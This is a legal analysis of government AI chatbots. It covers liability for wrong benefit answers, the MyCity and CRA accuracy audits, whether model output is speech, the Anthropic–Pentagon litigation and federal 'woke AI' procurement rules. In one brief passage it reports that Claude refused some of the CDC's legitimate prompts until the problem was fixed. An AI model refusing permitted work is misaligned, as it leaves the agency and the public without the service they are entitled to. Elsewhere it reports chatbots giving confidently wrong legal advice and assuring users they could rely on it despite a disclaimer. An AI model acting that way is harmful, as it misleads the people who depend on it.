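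The department in the example belongs to a state, which gives the family a better chance. In *Lentz v. McMahon* (1989), the California Supreme Court allowed welfare claimants to argue estoppel at an administrative hearing if an official's conduct had made them miss a procedural step, but not if they failed to meet a substantive requirement. The family was under the actual income limit and failed only to apply. In California, it might therefore recover the full $4,800. The state could object that the federal government pays for food assistance and that *Richmond* should apply to federal money even when a state distributes it.

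### Relief under statutes and due process

Congress later created a remedy for people in Hansen's position, in a 1989 law that the Court quoted in *Richmond*. If misinformation from a Social Security "officer or employee" stops someone from applying for certain benefits, the agency treats her as having applied when she received the misinformation or when she became eligible, whichever is later. If the family's $4,800 were Social Security money, they could recover all of it under this law, but they would have to persuade the agency that its employees had provided the answer through the chatbot.

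The food assistance statute is less helpful. It requires states to restore up to a year of benefits that they wrongly denied or ended, but this family never applied, so the department never denied them anything.

Tax law has a narrower remedy. Section 6404(f) of the tax code, as Tax Notes reproduces it, requires the IRS to cancel penalties caused by its own wrong advice. The advice must have been given "in writing by an officer or employee" in response to a specific written request from the taxpayer, who must have supplied adequate and accurate information and reasonably relied on the advice. The regulations count a reply as advice only if it applies the law to the taxpayer's own facts.

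A chat transcript could meet several of these conditions. The taxpayer types a specific question, and a modern chatbot can address her circumstances, which a general web page cannot. But the phrase "officer or employee" is again an obstacle, and the IRS would probably win on that wording until Congress or the Treasury changed it. Even a successful claim would cancel only the penalty. If a taxpayer underpaid by $4,800 and the IRS added a 20% penalty, she could save $960 but would still owe the $4,800.

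Due process mostly protects people from punishment. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a company could defend itself against criminal charges by showing that the government's regulations had misled it about what was illegal. Justice Rehnquist, concurring in *Heckler*, described this as a right to fair warning, not as estoppel. So if the chatbot told a recipient she didn't have to report birthday money, she would have an argument against a fraud charge.

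A due process claim would probably not get the family money, because a careless mistake does not usually violate due process (*Daniels v. Williams*, 1986). Someone who had already received a denial might do better. In *Gonzalez v. Sullivan* (1990), a federal appeals court found a Social Security denial notice unconstitutional because it misled people about the consequences of not appealing. An applicant who missed an appeal because a chatbot gave her similar advice could ask for her case to be reopened, and might then win the $4,800.

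### Suing the agency or the vendor

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for many wrongs that its employees commit, but it excludes claims for misrepresentation, whether careless or deliberate. The Court remarked in *Richmond* that Richmond's claim was in effect one for misrepresentation, and the family's would be too. A claimant can sometimes avoid the exclusion by showing that careless work caused the harm, as a homeowner did in *Block v. Neal* (1983) after a federal agency poorly supervised the construction of her house. That argument probably wouldn't help the family, because their whole loss came from believing a statement.

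The act also excludes libel and slander. If a federal chatbot falsely told shoppers that a grocer had been convicted of benefits fraud, the grocer could not recover from the government for the damage to his reputation.

States set their own rules on when people can sue them. California protects public bodies from liability for their employees' misrepresentations. New York's courts generally require proof that the agency owed the injured person a special duty beyond its duty to the public. Some states also cap damages. Under *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), a federal court could not order a state to pay past benefits from its treasury, so the family would usually have to sue in state court.

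The vendor does not have the state's immunity, but the family has no contract with the vendor. Courts are also reluctant to make a company pay for purely financial losses that strangers suffer by relying on its information. In *Heckler*, the trial court held that Travelers was not independently liable for its bad advice. The vendor might also claim the protection that contractors get when they carry out the government's lawful instructions, or raise a free-speech defense.

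The strength of a claim against the vendor depends heavily on what caused the error. If the department loaded an old leaflet, the vendor can say its software worked as intended. The family's claim is strongest if the documents gave the right figure and the model produced a false one anyway, particularly if the vendor knew this kept happening. Even then, $4,800 would not cover a lawyer's fees, so the claim makes sense only in small claims court or as part of a class action.

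| Route | Likely recovery of the $4,800 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Estoppel against a federal agency | $0 | The Appropriations Clause |
| Estoppel against a state agency | Often $0; perhaps $4,800 in a state like California | State law, and the use of federal money |
| Restoration under the food assistance statute | Probably $0 | The family never applied |
| Social Security misinformation law | $0; up to $4,800 for Social Security benefits | It does not cover food assistance |
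| Tax penalty relief | $0 | It cancels only tax penalties |
| Due process | $0 | Mainly a defense against punishment |
| Federal Tort Claims Act | $0 | The misrepresentation exclusion |
| State tort claim | Usually $0; at most $4,800 | Immunity and the special-duty rule |
| Claim against the vendor | At most $4,800, before legal costs | Little precedent for a duty to the family |
| Private act of Congress | Up to $4,800 | Congress has to pass it |

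Congress sometimes passes private acts, such as the one the Court cited in *Richmond*, which repaid servicemen who had joined the wrong retirement plan after bad advice. A single family with a screenshot of a chatbot's wrong answer is unlikely to get such an act.

### The airline that had to pay

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that a customer could fly first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the deadline, but Air Canada refused the claim.

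In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay a customer C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed the customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate, and had caused the customer a loss through reasonable reliance on the chatbot's answer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

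If the benefits department were an airline, the same reasoning would probably give the family its $4,800. The department's chatbot is no less a part of the department, but Air Canada was paying from its own funds and was subject to the ordinary law of misrepresentation. American law excludes that claim against the federal government and presumes that the public knows the published rules. The majority in *Merrill* made the same distinction between private and public insurers 77 years before *Moffatt*.

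The Air Canada incident came up at a panel in New York in March 2024. Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, was promoting the city's chatbot. "That can't happen to government," he said, meaning a city could not risk losing people's trust even once.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York launched the chatbot on Microsoft's AI service in the fall of 2023 to help business owners follow city rules. The city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages. In March 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY, two nonprofit newsrooms, tested it with questions about housing, labor and consumer rules.

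The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the chatbot's answers said businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three answers were wrong, though rare exceptions let some landlords refuse vouchers. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage. Engadget's *NYC’s business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* adds that it was wrong about whether employers must tell staff of schedule changes.

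A restaurant owner who kept his workers' tips because of this advice would still owe them the money. He could show the chatbot's answer to a judge considering a penalty, but its mistake wouldn't reduce what he owed the workers, because they had never consulted it.

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city added a warning that it was "a beta product" and that people should not use its answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked whether it could use the chatbot for professional business advice, the chatbot said yes. A tenant attorney asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if a landlord did not make repairs, and the chatbot answered with a firm no. When the reporters asked it the same question twice, in identical words, both replies were very different from the one the attorney got.

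The city improved some answers and appeared to narrow the questions the chatbot would take, but in March 2025 it also expanded the chatbot to cover general city services. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said he would close it to save money. He put its cost at around half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), building its foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and the cost of maintenance was unclear. The chatbot was offline by February 4. The figure of more than $100 million that also appears in discussions of MyCity is for the whole online portal.

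### How often official answers are wrong

A month before the announcement, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) examined the chatbot's performance. The technology office claimed the chatbot was more than 95% accurate, but the auditors found that the office had left some user questions out of the calculation. They put the rate for August 2025 at between 84.8% and 92.7% when all questions were counted.

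Canada's Auditor General tested Charlie, the national tax agency's chatbot, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). The office also tested the agency's staff by telephone. The Government of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency’s contact centres* gives the accuracy rates, and Daily Hive's *Canadians calling CRA face delays, often given wrong info, auditor general finds* gives the number of calls.

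| Source of the answers | Sample | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| MyCity, accuracy | User questions in August 2025 | 7.3% to 15.2% inaccurate |
| MyCity, questions it should have answered | 48 questions | 23 unanswered (48%) |
| Charlie | 6 questions | 4 inaccurate (67%) |
| Other public AI tools | The same 6 questions | 1 inaccurate (17%) |
| Canadian tax staff, individual tax | Part of 167 calls | 83% inaccurate |
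| Canadian tax staff, business tax and benefits | Part of 167 calls | About 46% inaccurate |

Six questions are too few to rank the Canadian tools, because Charlie's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) describes Charlie as a rule-based program, so its score is poor evidence about language models. The agency moved to a generative version in November 2025 and reported about 90% accuracy in its own tests before release, according to Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA’s $18 Million ‘Charlie’ Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*.

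The telephone results are the most useful comparison. A chatbot that is wrong one time in ten may still be much better than the person a caller would otherwise reach, and some callers may not reach anyone. But even a small error rate can produce many wrong answers. MyCity received more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and at the auditors' August error rates, between 160 and 330 of the answers would have been wrong.

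The auditors also found that the wording of a question changed the result. The chatbot failed to help with "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but answered in detail when they changed the ending to "5 year old kid". People who write English less fluently may therefore get worse service, and an average accuracy rate would not show this. The New York City Comptroller (2025) recommended structured testing for inaccurate or inconsistent answers. The technology office disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations, including this one.

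### What disclaimers achieve

A disclaimer mainly weakens the claim that someone reasonably relied on an answer. Both estoppel and misrepresentation require that reliance. A disclaimer adds little protection for a federal agency, which would usually win anyway. It helps a state agency more, and probably the vendor most, because the vendor has fewer other defenses.

A disclaimer's wording and placement matter. By January 2026, visitors to MyCity had to accept its limitations before they could type a question, so they would have struggled to argue that they missed the warning. But a judge might give less weight to a disclaimer that contradicts the purpose of the service, for example if a department invites people to ask about income limits and then tells them not to rely on the answers. *Moffatt* does not settle this, because Air Canada never produced the contract terms that it said protected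 it.

Disclaimers can also hurt users who need a defense. If the department accused a recipient of fraud for not reporting birthday money, its lawyers could say that the chatbot's page had warned her to check the answer.

A general warning that "responses may be inaccurate" would have been nearly useless to the family, because it would not have helped them guess that $2,100 should be $2,800. MyCity was still in "beta" more than two years after its launch, and officials told the auditors they had no plans to change that.

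The department could do more good by putting this sentence beside every answer about eligibility: "You can apply today whatever answer this chatbot gives, and only a caseworker can decide whether you are eligible." Food assistance generally starts from the date of the application, so a family that followed this advice would have lost little or nothing.

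## Deciding whether the vendor is the speaker, and what it may refuse

Suppose the human services department wants its benefits chatbot to defend the work requirement, and the vendor replies that its model takes no side on disputed policies. The vendor adds that the model's answers are the vendor's own speech, so the First Amendment protects its refusal. A court would have to decide whether a model's output is anyone's protected speech, and whether it remains the vendor's speech after an agency has bought the model, given it instructions and put it on an official website.

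### Whether a model's output is speech

Developers rely most on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had limited large social media platforms' ability to remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Kagan's majority opinion explained that a platform such as Facebook expresses itself when it selects and ranks posts under its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does by choosing articles. A state may not override those choices to produce what it considers a better balance of views. Justice Alito, writing for three justices, called this part of the opinion nonbinding.

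A developer also makes choices under its own standards when it trains a model, and it may publish a document describing how the model should behave, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. But the feeds in *Moody* consisted of posts that people had written. The majority also did not address algorithms that respond only to users' behavior and don't apply the platform's own standards.

Justice Barrett's concurrence raised a doubt that matters more for chatbots. She imagined platform owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let it work out what is hateful, and she asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has then made an expressive choice. She did not answer, but she thought technology might weaken the link between what a platform does and the ideas its owners want to express.

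Her doubt affects some chatbot answers more than others. If the developer wrote a rule against volunteering opinions on disputed policies, a refusal to discuss the work requirement carries out a choice that people made. If the model instead praises the requirement for reasons nobody at the company anticipated, the link between the answer and a human choice is much weaker. If the model invents an income limit, it is hard to find any link.

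A federal trial court in Florida took up Barrett's doubt in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, had died by suicide after months of conversations with invented characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, which argued that the First Amendment protected the characters' words as it protects films and video games. Judge Anne Conway replied that the company had to show why its output resembled those media in ways that matter for First Amendment protection. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech.

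The court ruled before hearing any evidence, its ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the case settled before an appeals court could review it. No appeals court appears to have answered the question since. The best-known 2026 rulings on an AI developer's free-speech rights, in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, concern the company's own statements rather than its model's output.

Legal scholars disagree about whether speech needs a speaker. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson are inclined to protect a model's output even though the model has no rights. They think the developer's rights may justify some protection, but they put more weight on the rights of users, who read the output and use it to write. The Supreme Court relied on recipients' rights in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that made Americans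 ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

Cass Sunstein (2024) reaches a similar result in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*. He also thinks the ordinary distinctions between kinds of speech restriction still apply. A law that banned chatbots from criticizing the work requirement would discriminate by viewpoint and would be very hard to defend. A law against fraud would be as valid for a chatbot as for a person.

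Peter Salib (2024) argues the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. He says nobody with First Amendment rights communicates anything when a model produces text. Developers build these systems to say almost anything, including things they have never thought of or would reject, so the output is no more their expression than a child's remarks are her parents'. He says the user is not the speaker either. Salib would still give models some protection as tools that help people speak and listen, like loudspeakers, but less than speech itself receives. He worries that full protection would block laws against dangerous output.

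David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison go further in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025). They argue that speech requires an intention to communicate, which a model lacks, so its output is not speech and users have no free-speech right to receive it.

*Lamont* does not settle the disagreement, because people had written the propaganda in that case. But the conclusion that a reader has no rights is hard to accept. If a state banned every chatbot answer that mentioned evolution, it would be trying to keep an idea from its residents, and it would be odd if the ban escaped the First Amendment because a machine had arranged the words. Salib's middle position avoids that result, though a court would still have to decide how much less protection to give.

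Users' rights hardly matter in the dispute between the department and its developer. They may protect a resident against a law that bans chatbots, but they do not give a company control over its customer's chatbot. The developer needs the argument based on creators' rights, which Volokh, Lemley and Henderson consider less important.

Claiming the output as its own speech can also cost a vendor money. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from many lawsuits over information provided by others. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware relied on *Moody* to treat TikTok's recommendations as TikTok's own expression, and held that section 230 therefore did not protect them. Section 230 probably does not cover text a model composes anyway. But a developer that claims the output as its own speech in one case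 will find it harder to deny responsibility for the $2,100 income limit in another.

### Speech made to order for an agency

If a court accepts that the developer speaks through its general-purpose model, does the developer still speak once the department has added its own documents and instructions and put its name above every reply?

The vendor's best precedent is *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). Lorie Smith, a Colorado web designer, wanted to make wedding websites, but not for same-sex couples, and feared that the state's antidiscrimination law would require her to serve them too. The Supreme Court ruled for her, 6–3. It held that the sites would be her own speech even though clients would order them, pay for them and supply their own stories. So a company doesn't automatically lose its speech rights by accepting money to express someone else's message.

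The facts favored Smith. She and the state had agreed that every site would be an original, customized work, and she intended to review each project before accepting it. The benefits chatbot's developer reviews none of its replies and may not know that the department is a customer, because a reseller arranged the sale. Smith also asked only to turn down work, so her case gives little support to a designer who delivers a site and then insists on choosing the couple's next announcement.

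The vendor is more like a speechwriter, who can refuse to write for a governor she dislikes and can publish her own opinions under her own name. Once she sells the governor a speech, though, he is the speaker, and he can cut passages she wants to keep. *Johanns* likewise treated the beef advertisements as the government's speech. Large developers' commercial terms commonly give customers ownership of the output, which fits this comparison, although owning a text is not quite the same in law as being its speaker.

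A contract can also settle what the vendor must do. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers named a source after promising him confidentiality. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bar him from seeking damages for the broken promise. A vendor that agrees to supply a chatbot to explain the department's policies could not later cite its freedom of speech to avoid paying for a breach.

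The vendor's claim to be the speaker is therefore most plausible for the general model, before any agency has adapted it. It is weaker for a filter that the reseller runs for the department, and weakest for a reply that restates the department's own policy paper. A trained refusal is harder to place, because the developer's earlier choice still shapes what residents see on the official site.

In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record showed that the agency suspected malice or disliked the solution. A public health agency needs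 to discuss diseases that a developer might reasonably block a consumer product from discussing. Neither side had to decide whose speech a refusal was, because both wanted the model to answer.

Before the sale, a vendor that does not want its model to answer can decline the contract, or offer a product that takes no side and let the department look elsewhere. It has little basis for overriding the department's instructions after the sale. If it did so secretly, a resident might even treat the vendor's choices as the state's, since the vendor would be running an official service.

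*Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) helps the vendor somewhat against that last argument. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that a private nonprofit running New York City's public access television channels was not a state actor. The majority stressed that the city did not own or lease the channels. The benefits chatbot is on the department's own website, so the vendor would have a harder time using the nonprofit's defense.

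### What an agency may demand from a company

The developer may object to values the government dictates even if the chatbot's replies are the department's speech. It would then argue that the government is using a contract to control the company. A term of a government benefit or contract is an *unconstitutional condition* when it burdens a constitutional right beyond what the program needs.

Keen Umbehr hauled trash for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, and often criticized the county's governing board. After the board ended his contract, he sued, claiming retaliation for his criticism. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects independent contractors from such retaliation. Courts must weigh the contractor's interest in speaking on public matters against the government's interest in getting the work done, using a test first developed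 for public employees in *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). The government can still win by showing that it would have ended the contract even without the criticism.

The Court left open whether a company that has never had a government contract could bring the same claim. A developer bidding for its first agency chatbot contract therefore has less certain protection than one already supplying the agency.

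*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (*AOSI*, 2013) deals with conditions that the government announces in advance. Congress had funded groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, provided that they did not use the money to promote prostitution and that they adopted a policy explicitly opposing it. The groups challenged the policy requirement, which they feared would hurt their work with prostitutes, and won 6–2. The Court reasoned that the government may define the activity it pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the program. The required policy did this because it committed the whole organization to a belief, so a group could not express that belief in the funded program and disagree with it elsewhere.

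Chief Justice Roberts admitted that the line is "hardly clear", because the government can describe almost any condition as part of its program. The demands the department might make illustrate this difficulty.

| The department's demand | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| The benefits chatbot must explain the department's reasons for the work requirement | Allowed, because it describes the service |
| The developer must adopt a company policy supporting the requirement | Unconstitutional under *AOSI* |
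| The developer must stop criticizing the requirement in public | Probably unconstitutional under *Umbehr* and *AOSI* |
| The developer's consumer chatbot must also defend the requirement | Probably unconstitutional, because the department is not buying that chatbot |
| The developer must retrain the model that it sells to everyone | Unsettled; much depends on whether it could supply a separate version |

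Retraining is hard to classify because a developer may sell the same model to a benefits office, a bank and a student, so a condition on the department's purchase can change what the student reads. The department would answer that it never asked for that, and that the developer can usually meet its needs with instructions or a special version. A court should ask for evidence that the developer can do so, including what a separate version would cost. If a separate version is cheap, the developer has chosen to change its public product. If it would cost as much as training a new model, the department's condition affects much more than the department's chatbot, whatever the contract says.

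### The "woke AI" order

This is roughly the dispute over the July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in Lawfare that the order is probably constitutional because the government is acting as a customer. It may decide which product it wants, and the order applies only to what companies sell to agencies. On this argument, the order is the kind of condition *AOSI* permits. *Rust*, in which the government limited what doctors said inside a program it paid for, supports the same conclusion.

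The argument is strong for software that federal employees use. An agency that buys a training manual can reject one it considers slanted, and the publisher has no right to make the agency buy it. The argument is almost as strong for a public chatbot that answers in the agency's name. If the Department of Agriculture may write its own leaflet about food assistance, it can presumably choose a model that will help write the leaflet the way the department wants.

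The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, have made the contrary case. They mainly worry that the order will affect models well outside government, because companies that want federal business may adjust the products everyone uses, especially if they cannot tell what "neutrality" requires. Critics also point out that the order takes a side in a political argument by singling out diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological bias.

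Vagueness alone may not invalidate the order. In *Finley*, the arts funding case, the Supreme Court was less troubled by imprecise standards for government grants than it would have been by a vague criminal law. A company that misunderstands a purchasing standard loses a sale but does not face criminal punishment. Taking a side does not by itself invalidate the order either, because an agency may prefer some ideas to others in its own speech.

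The effect on other products is the better objection, but a court would need evidence of it. If a developer's emails showed that officials had threatened its federal contracts unless it changed its consumer chatbot, that would look like the indirect coercion alleged in *Vullo*, with the contract as the means. Without such evidence, a company that changes its public model to simplify its business has a weak claim that the government made it do so. Rozenshtein's conclusion therefore seems right about the order as written, but a vendor could still win a challenge to how a particular agency applied it.

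Rozenshtein also filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This isn't a contradiction, because a government may be free to choose what it buys without being free to punish a company for refusing to sell.

### Anthropic's refusal

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. Its contract terms were looser than those for ordinary customers but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human control. Anthropic could not see how the Department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions.

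For a long time, the limits did not seem to bother the Department. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. But that fall, during talks about a new deployment, it asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans.

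Both sides argued in public and in private. Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for firm limits on AI in surveillance and weapons. On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth met him and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without restrictions. Amodei announced on February 26 that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

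The next afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" in a social media post and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter followed on March 4. That morning, the under secretary who wrote the memo justifying the designation emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

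Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In San Francisco, it challenged the President's order, the ban on contractors, and a designation under a 2010 defense procurement law. It also asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review an exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on its main claims without a trial.

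Anthropic had to meet the same retaliation test as a resident who loses access to the chatbot for criticizing the governor. The government said the dispute involved only contract negotiations, not speech. Lin disagreed, because public argument about the limits of military AI concerns the public even if it starts with a contract. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter others.

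The harder question was whether the government had punished Anthropic for speaking or for refusing the contract term. Lin found direct evidence of punishment for speech in the government's four-page memo justifying its action. In it, the government complained that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the Department and had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

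The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin rejected this for two main reasons. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years without causing distrust. The government was also now arguing that the company might secretly alter a future model to suit its "moral and policy judgments" whatever the contract said, which implied that the government would have acted even if Anthropic had accepted the new term.

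She also declined to use the more flexible *Pickering* test for contractors. The government had barred Anthropic from all federal work and told private companies to stop dealing with it. These actions went well beyond ending a contract and used the government's power to govern rather than its power as a buyer. She wrote that Anthropic would win even under *Pickering*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found violations of due process and of the procurement statute.

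The decision also bears on whether a vendor can challenge an agency under administrative law. Several agencies described dropping Claude as "internal IT housekeeping". Lin held that for nine of them, including the Department of War and the General Services Administration, the orders to stop were final agency action, because Anthropic lost the agency as a client and could not seek its business in future. It was not clear that five others, including Health and Human Services, had finished deciding. An agency that quietly switches models for ordinary reasons should face less risk of a challenge, because Lin tied her finding to the President's unlawful order.

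Lin repeatedly said that the Department could choose its own AI vendor, and her ruling does not stop it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, thought she still gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of essential software. That uncertainty is a serious reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to forbid a company that makes uniforms from using Claude for payroll.

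### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on September 25, 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They accepted the Department's security concerns, including what Katsas called the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

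Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's free speech analysis. Like Lin, he accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that excluding Claude harmed the company. But he found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had argued for AI safety since its founding, and the Department had still made a $200 million agreement with it. Negotiations also continued after Amodei's January essay. The Department acted only after Anthropic rejected the "all lawful uses" term.

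Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's remarks about "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology", because Hegseth also complained in the same post about the company's refusal to give the Department full access. "The nub of this dispute was contractual", Katsas wrote. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not reach the First Amendment question.

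The two courts therefore read much of the same history differently. Katsas compared the Department's behavior before and after the refusal, while Lin compared the private negotiations, which stayed polite, with the punishment that followed public criticism. Both comparisons are reasonable, but Amodei refused the term and publicly criticized it in the same announcement on February 26, so timing alone can't show which one the Department was reacting to. The memo's complaints about the press seem to be better evidence of motive than the timing, and they favor Lin's reading.

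The judges were also reviewing different actions. Katsas considered an exclusion from the Department's own supply chain, which resembles a purchasing decision. Lin reviewed a ban across the whole government and an order to private businesses. A rejected contract term explains those measures much less well, so part of her ruling could survive even if every court accepted his.

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (TPAF 2026) had cited *AOSI* in urging the D.C. Circuit to treat the measures as unconstitutional conditions that reached outside the relevant contracts. Katsas analyzed the First Amendment claim as one of retaliation. So did Lin, who expressly left undecided whether the government had also discriminated by content or viewpoint.

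### What the rulings leave undecided

Neither court decided whether Claude's output is speech, or whether a developer's limits on its model are themselves expressive. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, noted that the California court had left the second question open. Katsas treated the refusal as business conduct, separate from the company's advocacy. If the refusal had itself been protected expression, finding that it caused the exclusion would have helped Anthropic's claim, not defeated it.

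A developer that refuses to let its model defend the work requirement might have a better argument on this point than Anthropic did, because refusing to produce one side's political argument is a choice about words. It resembles the choices in *Moody* and *303 Creative* more than a restriction on autonomous weapons does, since that restriction mainly governs what a customer does with software. Even if the argument succeeded, it would only protect the developer from punishment and would not entitle it to the contract.

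On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It warned that the panel's decision exposes American companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The court had not ruled on the request by mid-November.

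Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and even if the full court rehears the case, it might not reach the First Amendment question. It could rule for Anthropic on the statute alone, as Henderson would have.

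The benefits department can handle its dispute with the developer without waiting for that ruling. If the developer won't supply a chatbot that defends the work requirement, the department can record that as its reason and buy from someone else. It should not put the developer's newspaper interviews in the file or tell the state's grocery chains to stop using the developer's software.

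## Putting values into a federal contract

An agency that buys a language model usually gets whatever values the developer trained into it. Federal agencies now have to bargain over some of those values. A presidential order sets two principles, a White House memo explains how agencies should apply them, and each agency writes contract clauses. The vendor signs only the contract, so small differences in wording between these documents can matter a lot.

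### The order and the memo

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025. The order contains two requirements for language models, called the "Unbiased AI Principles".

The *truth-seeking* principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The *ideological neutrality* principle requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the model's output unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily find out about them.

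That exception makes the neutrality principle partly a disclosure rule. The order told OMB, the White House budget office, to let vendors comply by disclosing a model's ideological judgments, for example by sharing its system prompt or test results. A developer whose model leans one way could therefore argue that it may still sell the model to an agency if it discloses the lean. It's unclear how strong this argument is, because the requirement that a model be a neutral tool has no such exception.

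In OMB's memorandum M-26-04, issued on December 11, 2025, Vought repeated both principles almost word for word but left out "such as DEI" without giving a reason. A memo can't amend a presidential order, so agency heads still have to follow the original. But if an agency copies the memo into its contracts, the clause won't single out DEI. The change makes the rule look more even-handed, although "such as" meant that DEI was only ever an example.

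### What vendors have to disclose

When an agency invites bids for a language model, it must request four things:

- an acceptable use policy, in which the developer usually sets out what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes such matters as training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to tell the vendor about outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox.

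Large developers already publish most of this for their ordinary customers, so the minimum probably adds little. An agency could receive all four items and still not know what instructions the system prompt contains on contested questions.

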